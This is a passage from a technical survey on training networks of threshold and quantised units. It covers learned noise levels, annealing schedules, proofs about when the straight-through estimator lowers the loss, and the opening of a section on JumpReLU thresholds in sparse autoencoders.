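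Li, Ren and Duan (2022), in *Hyperparameter on-line learning of stochastic resonance based threshold networks*, gave every hidden unit its own noise level and threshold. They compared stochastic gradient descent with the optimiser Adam. In one test, they trained one input weight and one noise level in a network with ten hidden units. Starting from a weight of −5 and a noise level of 1, gradient descent reached a mean squared error of 0.00115. Starting from −2.3 and 0.2, it got stuck on a flat part of the loss, while Adam reached 0.00111. Adam can cross flat regions because its steps don't shrink in proportion to the gradient.

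Training all the parameters with Adam reduced the error to 0.000011. The ten noise levels all started at 1 and settled at different values above zero. The table compares the two optimisers further.

| Test | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Units per array for an error of 0.0004, function of one input | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Test error, function of two inputs | 0.1012 | 0.00075 |
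| Test accuracy on MNIST digits, 10 units per array | 97.63% | 98.41% |

In the first row, the network trained by Adam has ten hidden units, but averaging requires 30,000 hard units to approximate a function of one variable. The smoothed version had a training error of only 0.000011, so nearly all of the remaining error of 0.0004 probably comes from the finite size of the arrays.

Classification needs far fewer units, because the network only has to make the correct one of its ten outputs the largest. The MNIST network had 20 convolutional filters followed by a single layer of noisy thresholds. Li and colleagues used 10,000 images, 2,000 of them for testing, so the difference between the optimisers is about 16 test images. They quote 97% for a fully connected network and 94.1% for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The result shows that the method works on an easy image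 task, but not what the noise contributes, because they don't give the accuracy of their own architecture with an ordinary activation function.

In *Training threshold neural networks by extreme learning machine and adaptive stochastic resonance*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2022) combined trained noise with the extreme learning machine, which draws the hidden weights at random and finds the output weights by least squares. This avoids the difficult problem of training the hidden weights, which set where the steps fall.

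### Noise as a regulariser

Noise can also reduce overfitting, where a network fits random errors in its training data. *Generalization of stochastic-resonance-based threshold networks with Tikhonov regularization* (2022) proves that noise in a threshold network acts as a generalised Tikhonov regulariser. Tikhonov regularisation adds a penalty to the loss that favours smoother or smaller solutions. The paper also reports better results on new data in regression and classification.

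An and colleagues show how such a penalty arises when the noise enters a smooth network at its input. Let f(x) be the network's output, t the target and L = ½(f(x) − t)² the loss. For small input noise σξ with mean 0 and variance 1, a Taylor expansion gives

E[L(x + σξ)] ≈ L(x) + ½σ²L″(x),

L″(x) = f′(x)² + (f(x) − t) · f″(x).

The first-order term, σξL′(x), drops out of the expansion because the noise averages to zero. If the network has learned the average target at each x, the part of L″ that contains f(x) − t also averages out over the data. This leaves the penalty ½σ²f′(x)², which is larger where the output changes more steeply.

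This derivation requires a function with two derivatives, so it does not apply directly to a bare step. It also assumes a small σ, but An and colleagues acknowledge that trained noise levels are often larger than 1. In a threshold network, the steepness also depends on the ratio of weights to noise, so larger weights can cancel the smoothing unless weight decay or a short training time keeps them small.

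An and colleagues tested regularisation on 19 noisy observations of a curve with several bumps, using one hidden layer of 14 units. They compared a sigmoid network with one that used Φ(a/σ).

| Activation | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.000019 | 0.040 |
| Φ(a/σ), σ = 5.65 | 0.0101 | 0.0194 |

The random errors in the observations had a variance of 0.01. The sigmoid network fitted these errors almost exactly, while the other network's training error was close to what the true curve would leave. However, using σ = 5.65 instead of σ = 1 also slows training, because it has the same effect as dividing the hidden layer's starting weights and Adam step size by 5.65. The experiment does not separate the effect of this slower training from that of the penalty on steep functions.

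### The starting value of the noise

In 2025, An and colleagues reported that noise levels trained by gradient descent can end at very different values depending on where they start, and that the network's performance varies with them. They attribute this to the loss having many local minima and saddle points. The redundancy between weights and noise is another reason, because it preserves some of the starting scale even when the network reaches an equally good solution.

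Their alternative, Bayesian optimisation, trains the network with one set of noise levels, fits a statistical model that predicts performance from those levels, and uses it to choose a promising set for the next trial. They ran 20 trials and compared the result with gradient training on CIFAR-10, using a nine-layer network with 13 noise levels, and on the reconstruction of fingerprint images.

These tests used GELU and ExLU, its counterpart for exponential noise, as activations instead of hard units. Both approach the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as the noise goes to zero.

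| Activation | Method for setting σ | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Fingerprint test loss, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no noise | 84.48% ± 0.17 | 5.28 ± 4.41 |
| GELU | gradient | 87.63% ± 0.09 | 4.36 ± 0.48 |
| GELU | Bayesian | 87.34% ± 0.30 | 4.43 ± 0.05 |
| ExLU | gradient | 87.66% ± 0.43 | 4.56 ± 0.60 |
| ExLU | Bayesian | 87.32% ± 0.44 | 3.28 ± 0.04 |

On CIFAR-10, gradient training did as well as Bayesian optimisation. On the fingerprints, its results varied about ten times as much between runs, and with ExLU they were also worse on average. Some ExLU networks failed to learn at all because σ became very small and the gradients exploded.

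The three-point gain over ReLU is hard to interpret, because the table has no GELU network with σ fixed at its usual value of 1. The gain may come from the smooth activation rather than from adjusting the noise. It disappeared in a 34-layer network, where both versions reached about 90%. Training the ReLU version of that network once took 27 minutes. One Bayesian trial took 59 minutes, so 20 trials would take almost 20 hours.

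*Optimized injection of noise in activation functions to improve generalization* trained the noise levels by gradient descent and again found that they generally stayed above zero and that accuracy on test images improved. The many consistent reports of non-zero noise levels are weaker evidence of a benefit than they seem, because a unit can keep a large σ simply by having large weights.

### The noise-modulated network

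In 2018, Ikemoto, Fabio DallaLibera and Koh Hosoda introduced a different noisy network. Its units, described earlier, fire when exactly one of two noise samples lies below the pre-activation, so their average response is 2F(1 − F). Since the units need noise to fire, the noise level also determines which ones take part. Ikemoto and colleagues fix the noise level rather than train it.

The network estimates the slope of each unit from its own samples. It evaluates the unit at a + h and a − h with the same noise, averages both outputs over T samples, and computes

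(average at a + h − average at a − h)/(2h).

At a = −0.5 and σ = 0.5, the exact slope is 0.661. With Ikemoto's usual settings of h = 0.2 and T = 64, the estimate averages 0.624, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Using separate noise for the two evaluations would raise the standard deviation to 0.19. The estimator doesn't require a formula for the noise distribution, and backpropagation can use the estimate in place of the step function's missing derivative.

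In 2026, Ikemoto also removed the backward pass through the weights. Backpropagation needs each connection's weight a second time to send errors downwards, which is awkward in some hardware. But a unit's random firing affects the next layer's pre-activations in proportion to those same weights. If zᵢ is the output of unit i and dⱼ is the pre-activation of unit j above it, then

wⱼᵢ ≈ Cov(dⱼ, zᵢ)/Var(zᵢ),

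provided that the units in a layer fluctuate independently. The network can thus estimate its weights from the samples it already produces, and use the estimates to pass errors down.

Ikemoto tested this on 1,000 training and 1,000 test images from MNIST, with 256 units in each hidden layer. The table shows the average test accuracy over three runs.

| Hidden layers | Backpropagation | Estimated weights | Estimated weights, repeated noise |
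|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.1% | 88.7% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 88.6% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 86.3% | 87.1% |

The estimates get worse with depth because units in a higher layer respond to the same random activity below them, so they no longer fluctuate independently. Repeating the same noise in the lower layers several times helps, because the activity below then stays the same and any remaining variation within the layer comes from its own noise. With four hidden layers, this recovers about 0.8 of the 1.9 percentage points lost.

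All three columns use the noisy units, so the table shows how estimating the weights affects accuracy, but not how much the noise reduces it. The accuracies are not comparable with the usual MNIST results because there were so few training images.

On a simpler task, fitting a sine curve, both backpropagation and the new rule worked for Gaussian noise levels between 0.2 and 1 and got worse outside that range. Noise with four bits of precision was generally as good as continuous noise, while one or two bits raised the error five- to eightfold.

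Sampling takes the most computation. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and a batch of 128 inputs, the rule with estimated weights needs about 1.1 million full multiplications per update, compared with 1.6 million for an ordinary noise-free network. But it also needs 104 million simple additions and a million random numbers. Ikemoto does not claim that it would save energy or time.

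### Removing the noise

Averaging many samples for every input is often too slow, so many applications need a network that runs without noise. Removing the noise all at once after training can change the outputs. For example, the unit trained to a target of 0.3 ended with a weight of −0.33. Without noise it outputs 0, and its squared-error loss rises from 0 to 0.045.

Wilson could remove the noise from the space robot's network because the variance term in its expected loss had pushed the units away from their thresholds. A network trained on average outputs lacks this term and can come to depend on intermediate values.

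Annealing removes the noise gradually, so that the remaining weights can adapt. A typical schedule keeps layer ℓ at its initial noise level until time t₁, then reduces it to zero by time t₂:

σ(t) = σ₀ · [(t₂ − t)/(t₂ − t₁)]ᵈ.

The exponent d sets the shape of the decline. The order of the layers matters, as a chain of two units shows. The first unit has a pre-activation of 0.5, so its hard output is 1. The second unit receives this output through a weight of 1 and has a bias of −0.9, so its hard pre-activation is 0.1 and its hard output is also 1.

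If the second unit hardens first, the noise level might be 0.5 in the first unit and 0.01 in the second. The first unit's average output is then 0.841, so the second unit's pre-activation is −0.059 and it outputs almost exactly 0, which is wrong. If the first unit hardens first, with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, it outputs nearly 1. The second unit's pre-activation is then 0.1 and its average output is 0.58, which is on the correct side of ½.

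Spallanzani and colleagues proved more generally that a smoothed network of step functions converges to the hard one for every input if the smoothing disappears faster in layers closer to the input. Specifically, the error each layer passes on must shrink faster than the width of the next layer's transition from 0 to 1. The smoothed output at the threshold must also approach H(0) = 1. Noise centred on zero gives ½ there at every noise level, so the noise needs a small nonzero mean that shrinks with σ.

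The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and for inputs that put no unit exactly on its threshold, hardening the layers in any order leads to the right limit. In practice, the theorem matters while some noise remains. The Whetstone method for spiking networks (Severa et al., 2019) had already hardened the layers from the input upwards as a rule of thumb.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Spallanzani and colleagues tested the theory on the eight-layer network described earlier (five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones). They trained it for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, and measured accuracy by cross-validation on the CIFAR-10 training images. The backward pass always used the slope of the smoothed activation. The forward pass used the hard output, a random noisy output or the average output.

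| Forward pass | Noise schedule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | fixed | about 86% |
| Random | fixed | about 82% |
| Average | annealed, best schedule | about 79% |
| Random | annealed layer by layer | about 83% |
| Hard | annealed layer by layer | slightly below 86% |

The first row is the ordinary straight-through estimator, in which the noise affects only the replacement derivative. None of the annealed versions beat it. With a hard forward pass, the network is the same in training and in use, so there is no noise to remove. A network that computes average outputs has to become a different network during training, and it lost about seven points.

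The order in which the layers hardened mattered much more than the shape of the noise. In each comparison of orders, the worst schedule started hardening the later layers first and finished all layers at the same time. Random sampling reduced the damage but did not remove it. For average outputs, the best schedules either hardened the layers one after another or started them together and finished the earlier ones first.

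Spallanzani and colleagues see this as support for their theorem, which concerns only the forward pass. The backward pass could also explain it, because a layer without noise has a zero derivative. If a later layer loses its noise early, no gradient reaches the layers below it. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

The same cut-off explains why annealing with a hard forward pass was slightly less accurate than fixed noise. The two schedules were equally accurate until epoch 400, when the learning rate dropped by a factor of ten and the network with fixed noise improved further. The annealed network had lost all its noise by epoch 350, so only its last layer could still learn. Annealing layer by layer does take less computation, because the backward pass can stop at the highest layer that has hardened.

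## When the straight-through direction can be trusted, 2019 to 2026

The straight-through update replaces the gradient of the training loss, which is zero almost everywhere. In a network with a hidden layer, the update is generally not the gradient of any function. Since 2019, researchers have nevertheless proved that it lowers the loss under certain conditions. Most of the proofs require Gaussian inputs and a single hidden layer, or noise that keeps every unit close to its threshold. In one special case the update does follow the gradient of a known loss, but the hidden layer then behaves like a single threshold unit.

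### Matching averages

For the single step f(x) = H(x − t) with target g(x) = x, the straight-through update can optimise the population loss instead of the training loss. If the constant 1 replaces H′, the derivative with respect to t for one example is x − f(x). At t = 0.8, where the training loss is flat, this derivative averages 0.3 over the five examples from before, which is also the slope of the population loss for uniform inputs. Averaged over uniform inputs, the derivative is ½ − (1 − t), or t − ½, which equals the slope of the population loss at every t.

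The agreement depends on uniform inputs. If larger inputs are more common, with density 2x between 0 and 1, the slope of the population loss is 2t(t − ½), so the best position is still 0.5. The straight-through average is t² − ⅓, which is zero at t = 0.577. This average has the wrong sign between 0.5 and 0.577, so gradient descent that follows it settles at 0.577, where the loss is 0.0450 instead of the 0.0417 at 0.5.

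The constant 1 can only make the average output equal the average target, which happens here at t = 0.577. It weights the errors on all examples equally, even though moving the step changes the output only for examples next to it. A window that includes only inputs within 0.1 of the step moves the stopping point to 0.540. A narrower window would bring it closer to 0.5, but fewer examples would contribute.

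### Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer

The first proof for a network in which both layers learn came from Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*. Their input consists of m patches, each a list of independent Gaussian numbers, and the same weight vector w applies to every patch. For patches z₁ to zₘ, the network outputs

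y = v₁H(z₁·w) + … + vₘH(zₘ·w).

A second network of the same form, with fixed weights w* and v*, supplies the targets. Training adjusts w and v using the average over unlimited data.

The case of one patch with v = v* = 1 is simple enough to work out. The two networks disagree when the input falls between their boundaries, which happens with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between w and w*. The population loss is therefore θ/(2π), and its gradient turns w towards w*. Let ŵ be w scaled to length 1, which is also the length of w*. The average straight-through gradients are

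constant 1: (ŵ − w*)/√(2π),

1 for positive pre-activations, otherwise 0: (ŵ − w*)/(2√(2π)).

Both point along the line from w* to ŵ, so gradient descent moves w in the direction w* − ŵ. The angle between this direction and the direction of steepest descent of the population loss is θ/2. This angle is always below 90 degrees, so a small enough step lowers the loss.

With several patches, the inner product of the second straight-through gradient and the true gradient is

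(v·v*)² sin θ / (2(2π)^(3/2) |w|),

which is never negative. Yin and colleagues proved that training with this one-sided derivative lowers the population loss at every step if the learning rate is small enough and w never becomes too short. The weights converge to a minimum or a saddle point, though the minimum need not be the best one. The same holds for a window that is 1 between 0 and 1. The inputs do not have to be Gaussian as long as their distribution is the same in every direction.

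### Where the constant 1 fails

For the constant 1, the inner product is also never negative, and is twice as large. But the proof also needs the update to go to zero whenever the inner product does. A step with learning rate η changes the loss by roughly −η times the inner product, plus a term proportional to η² times the squared length of the update. If the inner product goes to zero while the update keeps its length, the second term eventually exceeds the first at any fixed learning rate.

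Replacing the step function's derivative with the constant 1 can make training unstable near some minima. With two patches and v* = (1, 0), the population loss has a poor local minimum where w points away from w* and v = (−⅓, ⅔). There, the one-sided derivative gives an average gradient of zero for w, while the constant 1 gives a gradient of length 0.089 that points along w. Updates with the constant 1 therefore shorten w without turning it, which does not affect the loss. Eventually w is so short that one step reverses it, and the loss jumps from 1/6 to 1/3.

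Leaving this minimum could help, because the correct weights have a loss of 0. Yin and colleagues found that the same instability can be harmful in larger networks. They trained networks with real-valued weights and quantised activations, starting from trained conventional networks. The table shows validation accuracy for three replacement derivatives. "Clipped" means 1 within the quantiser's range and 0 outside it.

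| Network and data | Bits per activation | Constant 1 | One-sided | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2 | 98.49% | 99.24% | 99.23% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 90.19% | 92.01% | 92.08% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

The choice of derivative makes little difference in the shallow LeNet-5 but a large one in ResNet-20. To check that the constant 1 was unstable and not just slow, Yin and colleagues used it to continue training from the good 4-bit solutions that the other two derivatives had found. Even with a learning rate of 0.00001, the training loss rose clearly within 20 epochs. After further training at the normal rate, the network ended at a much worse solution.

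The theory covers both the one-sided and the clipped derivative, so it does not predict the table's result for the 2-bit ResNet-20, where the one-sided derivative failed. Yin and colleagues attribute this failure to the same kind of instability, which appeared more slowly. Their proof applies to one hidden layer of two-level units, whereas ResNet-20 has many layers and its quantisers have several levels.

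### From the on-off difference to a slope

Noise inside the network provides a justification that needs no assumption about the inputs. Shekhovtsov and colleagues derived the straight-through estimator from the exact on-off difference in three approximations:

1. Flipping a unit changes the firing probabilities in the next layer. The probability of a whole pattern is a product of these, and the first approximation replaces the change in the product with a sum of separate changes.
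2. The second replaces each change in firing probability with the slope of the smoothed activation times the connecting weight.
3. The third replaces the change in the loss when a unit in the last hidden layer flips with the derivative of the loss.

The first approximation alone gives the method that Shekhovtsov and colleagues compared with ARM and REINFORCE. It is more accurate when flipping a unit changes the firing probabilities in the next layer only slightly. If a flip raises the firing probabilities of two units from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability that both fire rises by 0.11, and the approximation gives 0.10. If the flip raises them from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability that both fire rises by 0.80, but the approximation gives 0.16. As Hinton's remark about small contributions suggests, all three approximations therefore work best in wide layers, where one unit has little influence on the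 next layer.

In the small network with five units per layer, the straight-through estimator was always less accurate than the method that makes only the first approximation. When Shekhovtsov and colleagues trained the large CIFAR-10 network, the two methods performed almost equally.

The replacement derivative has to match the noise, as in Gygax and Zenke's later derivation. Shekhovtsov and colleagues used logistic noise and tested replacing the matching derivative with a window. This made the gradient estimates much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, training with the window diverged in two of three data-augmentation settings, even though it used a smaller learning rate than training with the matching derivative.

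Courbariaux and colleagues had trained binarised networks on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of window, but they used batch normalisation and an adaptive optimiser, whereas Shekhovtsov and colleagues deliberately left out batch normalisation and used gradient descent with momentum. A mismatch between noise and derivative may therefore harm training less when the rest of the training method controls pre-activations and step sizes.

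### Conditions for zero bias

For Gaussian noise, Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi (2025), in *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*, looked for conditions under which the estimator has no bias at any depth. They credit Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2021) with an earlier result that it is unbiased if the loss is multilinear, that is, linear in each unit's output when the others stay fixed. Upper layers of threshold units break this assumption. Walker and colleagues proved that three conditions are enough:

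1. The firing probability of every unit is a sum of separate contributions from the units below it.
2. The firing probabilities of the output units do not vary with the noise in the layer below.
3. The loss is linear in the outputs.

Taken literally, the second condition would prevent the hidden units from influencing the output, but it is stronger than necessary. The straight-through estimate is exact if every firing probability is a linear function of the pre-activation and the loss is linear in the outputs. The expected loss is then linear in the outputs of every layer, so each on-off difference equals a slope. But in this case the average output is only a linear function of the first hidden layer's firing probabilities, so the later hidden layers add nothing to what the average can represent.

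The function Φ(a/σ) is not linear, but short pieces of it are nearly straight, especially around a = 0, where its curvature is zero. Walker and colleagues conclude that the bias is small if a/σ stays close to its mean in every unit, and that a mean near zero is best. They bound the probability that all units stay within a distance ε of their means:

P(all within ε) ≥ 1 − Σᵢ Var(aᵢ/σᵢ)/ε².

This bound gives little assurance for large networks. With 1,000 units and ε = 0.5, it is positive only if the standard deviation of a/σ in a typical unit is below about 0.016. The result is more useful as guidance to keep a/σ small during training than as a guarantee for a particular network.

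The estimate's bias grows with depth because each layer's estimate depends on the estimates above it. In the earlier chain of two noisy units, the estimate was 29% too small. If we add more units with the same weight, bias and noise, each link multiplies the ratio of the estimate to the correct value by 0.709. The estimate is half the correct value after two links, 18% after five and 3% after ten.

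### Bayesian weights as a remedy

Walker and colleagues then designed a training method that keeps a/σ small. As in Bartlett and Downs's networks, the weights are Gaussian random variables. Bayesian training adds a penalty for moving the weight distribution away from a prior distribution. If training also chooses the width of the prior, the penalty for a weight with mean μ and standard deviation s is, up to a constant,

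½ ln(1 + (μ/s)²).

This controls the ratio for each weight, but the bias depends on the ratio for each unit, so Walker and colleagues applied the same formula to the units, with a/σ in place of μ/s. In the running example, a/σ is −1 and the penalty is 0.347. Doubling the noise lowers the penalty to 0.112. As the network improves, reducing the noise lowers the loss, but the penalty counteracts this reduction before the slopes vanish.

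They tested the method on CIFAR-10, SHD and DVS Gesture, a set of hand gestures recorded with the same kind of sensor as N-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 networks used binary units, and the others used spiking neurons. The table shows test accuracy over five runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | DVS Gesture | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradient with batch normalisation | 91.1% ± 0.6 | 94.0% ± 0.8 | 84.3% ± 1.3 |
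| Surrogate gradient without it, better width | not tested | 90.3% ± 1.3 | 72.1% ± 1.6 |
| Full Bayesian method | 88.0% ± 0.2 | 93.5% ± 1.0 | 85.1% ± 1.3 |
| Mean weights and fixed variance | 90.3% ± 0.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Bayesian method without the penalty | 45.3% ± 0.5 | 75.3% ± 1.8 | 70.3% ± 1.1 |

On the two spiking tasks, the Bayesian method matched batch normalisation without using it, but on CIFAR-10 it was three points worse. The simplified version in the fourth row came closer, although it uses the mean weights in the forward pass and so contains no noise. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the theory, which concerns noisy networks. They suggest that the lower variance of a deterministic pass outweighs the extra bias.

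On CIFAR-10, the networks in the last two rows differ only in the penalty, and their accuracies differ by 45 points. The penalty keeps a/σ small, which both reduces the bias and prevents the slopes from vanishing. Walker and colleagues measured the second effect and found that, after 30 epochs, gradients kept their size from layer to layer in networks with the penalty or batch normalisation but faded in networks with neither. They did not measure the bias in these networks, so the experiments do not show that reducing it helped.

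Another of their tests suggests that some of the bias is harmless. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary straight-through estimator did slightly better than the 1/2 estimator, which removes the bias for a single unit with a quadratic loss. Using the slope of the loss at only one of the two outputs did worse, especially if only units that had fired received a gradient.

The method did not stabilise deep networks without residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer. The strength of the penalty also needs tuning.

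### Regression with many quantised inputs

The results so far concern the gradient at one point in training. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) follows the whole course of training in a simpler model, a linear regression with no hidden units in which quantisers round both the weights and the inputs. The updates change real-valued copies of the weights and treat the weight quantiser's derivative as 1.

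As the number of inputs grows, random fluctuations average out and the error follows a differential equation. Simulations with 500 to 900 inputs closely matched the equation. The error plateaus at first, then drops sharply. A quantiser range that is too narrow delays the drop and leaves a larger final error.

Quantising the inputs can make training more stable. If the weights are neither quantised nor penalised, the learning rate must stay below 2 divided by the mean squared quantised input. For unquantised inputs of variance 1, the limit is 2. Quantising them to three levels at −1, 0 and 1 reduces the mean square to 0.617 and raises the limit to 3.24. Levels at −2, 0 and 2 lower the limit to 1.58.

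The final error shows the same matching of averages as the single step at the start of this section. Suppose that all the true weights are equal, and that the best unquantised value lies a fraction p of the way from one level to the next, with a gap of Δ between levels. With a very small learning rate, quantising the weights adds an error proportional to

Δ² p(1 − p).

This is the error when a fraction p of the weights take the upper level and the rest take the lower one, so that their average equals the best value. Rounding all of them to the nearest level gives a smaller error, unless the best value lies exactly on a level or halfway between two, where the errors are equal. At p = 0.1, the straight-through solution adds 0.09Δ², while rounding adds only 0.01Δ².

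### How many examples are enough

Yin and colleagues assumed unlimited data. *Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) extends the analysis to finite data sets and to networks whose hidden weights are also binary. The network has the same patch structure, but its output weights v are fixed and known. Each of the n hidden weights is +1/√n or −1/√n and has a real-valued copy that accumulates the updates. The inputs are again Gaussian, and a network with weights w* generates the targets.

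They proved that with N examples, the straight-through gradient is close to

|v|² (w − w*)/(2√(2π)),

with an error in each component of order √(n/N). For one patch with v = 1, this is the formula from the unlimited-data case. A weight with the right sign contributes 0 to w − w*, and one with the wrong sign contributes 2/√n in size. The copy of a wrong weight therefore moves steadily towards the right sign if 1/√n is larger than √(n/N), which requires N to be larger than about n².

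Jeong and colleagues showed that with on the order of n² examples, each weight spends most of training on the correct side of zero. Averaging the weights over training and taking the signs then recovers w* exactly. Their simulations also needed about n² examples. It is harder for all the weights to be correct at the same moment. With N examples, each weight is wrong for a fraction of training on the order of n/√N. This fraction has to fall below about 1/n, which gives their second condition, that N be on the order of n⁴. For n = 100, the two conditions are 10,000 and 100 million examples, up to constant factors that depend on the output weights and the noise in the targets.

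With noisy targets, training does not stay at the correct weights after finding them. The average gradient there is not exactly zero, so the real-valued copies keep drifting until one crosses zero and its weight flips. The flip creates an error, which pushes the weight back. Jeong and colleagues proved that training returns to the correct weights again and again, and that with a probability of at least about one half it also keeps leaving them. They note that others had seen similar oscillations late in training on ImageNet. When a network's weights oscillate like this, the last set can be worse than an average over recent ones.

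The guarantee does not hold for all inputs. The straight-through method failed in experiments with non-Gaussian data, and normalising the data improved its results. Batch normalisation therefore has another use besides keeping pre-activations inside the window.

### A hidden layer that trains as a perceptron

Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, needs no Gaussian inputs and no second network to supply the targets. The network has m hidden threshold units and classifies each input x as y = +1 or −1 by the sign of

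f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ sⱼH(wⱼ·x).

The output signs sⱼ are fixed at +1 or −1, and H(0) = 0. The hidden weights wⱼ all start at zero, and the replacement derivative is the constant 1. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, ρ − y f(x)), which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least ρ.

The proof that this network trains as a perceptron takes three steps. First, the update for hidden unit j is

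wⱼ ← wⱼ + ηβ y sⱼ x/√m,

where β is 1 if the loss still has a slope on this example and 0 otherwise. Only the sign sⱼ differs between hidden units. Since all the weights start at zero, they always have the form

wⱼ = sⱼu/√m,

with one vector u for the whole layer, which follows the rule u ← u + ηβ y x.

Second, the units with sⱼ = +1 fire exactly when u·x is positive, which makes the output positive, and those with sⱼ = −1 fire exactly when u·x is negative, which makes the output negative. Therefore f(x) has the same sign as u·x, and the network is a linear classifier.

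Third, the output has only two possible sizes when u·x is not zero, and both are √m/2 if half the signs are positive. If √m/2 is at least ρ, the loss has a slope only when the classification is wrong or u·x is zero. Then β is 1 exactly for the mistakes, and the rule for u is the perceptron rule. With ρ = 1, four hidden units are enough to meet this condition.

This reduction, which Ying does not present as new, shows that the hidden layer contributes nothing in this setting, however wide it is. For example, a network with a constant input for the biases can compute exclusive-or using four hidden units, each responding to one of the four input patterns, with two positive and two negative output signs. Training from zero never finds this solution, because no single threshold unit can compute exclusive-or. As with Rosenblatt's two identical hidden units, the task requires the units to differ,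 but the updates never separate them.

Random starting weights help less than one might expect. The update is the same for all units up to sign, so at any time

wⱼ = wⱼ(start) + sⱼu/√m.

The network is no longer linear in general, but training still finds only one vector u, and the differences between units with the same output sign never change. A derivative that depends on the pre-activation, such as the window, removes this restriction because units at different distances from their thresholds receive different updates. It does not help when the weights start at zero, because all the pre-activations then have the same size, and any derivative that is symmetric around the threshold has the same value for all of them. Learning different features therefore requires either unequal starting weights together with a derivative that varies, or output weights that change during training.

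This restriction lets Ying show that the update follows a slope of the convex loss max(0, −y u·x), which is zero for a correct classification and otherwise grows with the distance from the boundary. Ying then bounds how much the trained weights change, on average, when one training example is replaced. After n² updates on n examples with a suitable step size, the expected loss on new data exceeds that of any fixed vector u by an amount of order 1/√n.

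A stronger result holds if some unit vector u* separates the classes with margin γ, so that y u*·x is at least γ for every example, and no input is longer than R. Each mistake raises u·u* by at least ηγ but raises |u|² by at most η²R². After M mistakes, ηγM is at most |u|, which is at most ηR√M, so M cannot exceed R²/γ². If we stop at a random point in one pass through n examples, the expected error rate on new data is therefore at most R²/(γ²n). With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this is 1%. The guarantee does not cover the final weights, and it applies only to problems that a single threshold unit can solve.

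### Direction and size

A common defence of biased gradients is that their size hardly matters as long as their direction is right. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, so changing that rate can cancel any factor that applies to the whole gradient. This explains why the bias does no harm in the running example, which has only one weight. In the network with one Gaussian patch, the constant 1 and the one-sided derivative also differ on average by a factor of exactly two, so halving the learning rate makes them equivalent.

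The argument fails if the direction is only roughly right. Near the poor minimum in the two-patch network, the constant 1 gives an update that agrees slightly with the true gradient, but the update does not shrink as this agreement disappears. On ResNet-20, even a tiny learning rate did not keep the weights near a good solution. The update's size can be safely ignored only when its direction agrees closely with the true gradient, or when the size shrinks as the agreement does, as with the one-sided derivative in Yin and colleagues' proof.

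In deep networks, errors in the size of individual derivatives also change the direction of the gradient. In the chain of noisy units, each estimated derivative had the right sign, but the one five links further down was only 18% of its correct size. If the true derivatives for two weights are equal and the estimator shrinks one of them to 18%, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is 0.82 instead of 1. Adam can largely correct this because it rescales each weight's update separately.

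However, Adam did not prevent the damage in an experiment by Walker and colleagues. They multiplied the straight-through signal at every unit by an extra factor, which in one version always lies between 0.23 and 0.25. This does little more than shrink the signal about fourfold at each layer, but the binary network trained significantly worse on CIFAR-10. In a residual network, part of the signal bypasses each layer at full size, so shrinking the rest changes how the two parts combine, and no later rescaling can restore the original mixture.

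## Learning the threshold itself in sparse autoencoders and low-bit networks, 2016 to 2026

Some networks must learn the position of a step as well as the weights that feed it. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for studying the internal activity of language models, learns a threshold for each feature, above which the feature counts as present. A low-bit network rounds its weights to a few levels and can learn the spacing between them. In sparse autoencoders, the straight-through rule estimates the true slope of the population loss with respect to the threshold. The backward pass looks much the same for rounded weights, but the rule lacks that justification there. A smooth activation function from May 2026 avoids the replacement derivative during training, but its slope still shrinks in deep networks.

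### A jump at a learned threshold

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. Single entries are hard to interpret, because the model appears to store more concepts than it has entries, as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

π = Wx + b,  fᵢ = g(πᵢ),  x̂ = f₁d₁ + … + f_M d_M + c.

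Here π is a list of M pre-activations, g is an activation function, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps x̂ close to x while leaving most of the fᵢ at zero. People can often tell what kind of text activates a feature.

Early sparse autoencoders used rectified linear units and a penalty on the sum of the feature activations fᵢ. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is 2 when its concept is present and 0.2 when it is absent. The rectifier leaves the 0.2 unchanged. Lowering the bias by 0.2 removes it but also reduces the 2 to 1.8, and the penalty shrinks that value further.

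Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the rectifier with the JumpReLU function,

f = π · H(π − θ),

which passes the pre-activation unchanged above a threshold θ and outputs 0 below it. With θ = 0.5, the two values in the example become 2 and 0. Each feature has its own threshold. The loss charges a fixed price λ for every active feature, whatever its size:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ · (number of active features).

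Above the threshold, f has slope 1 in π, so the reconstruction error trains the encoder weights in the usual way. The threshold appears only inside step functions, both in f and in the count of active features, so the derivative with respect to the threshold is zero for almost every example.

### The slope as a density at the threshold

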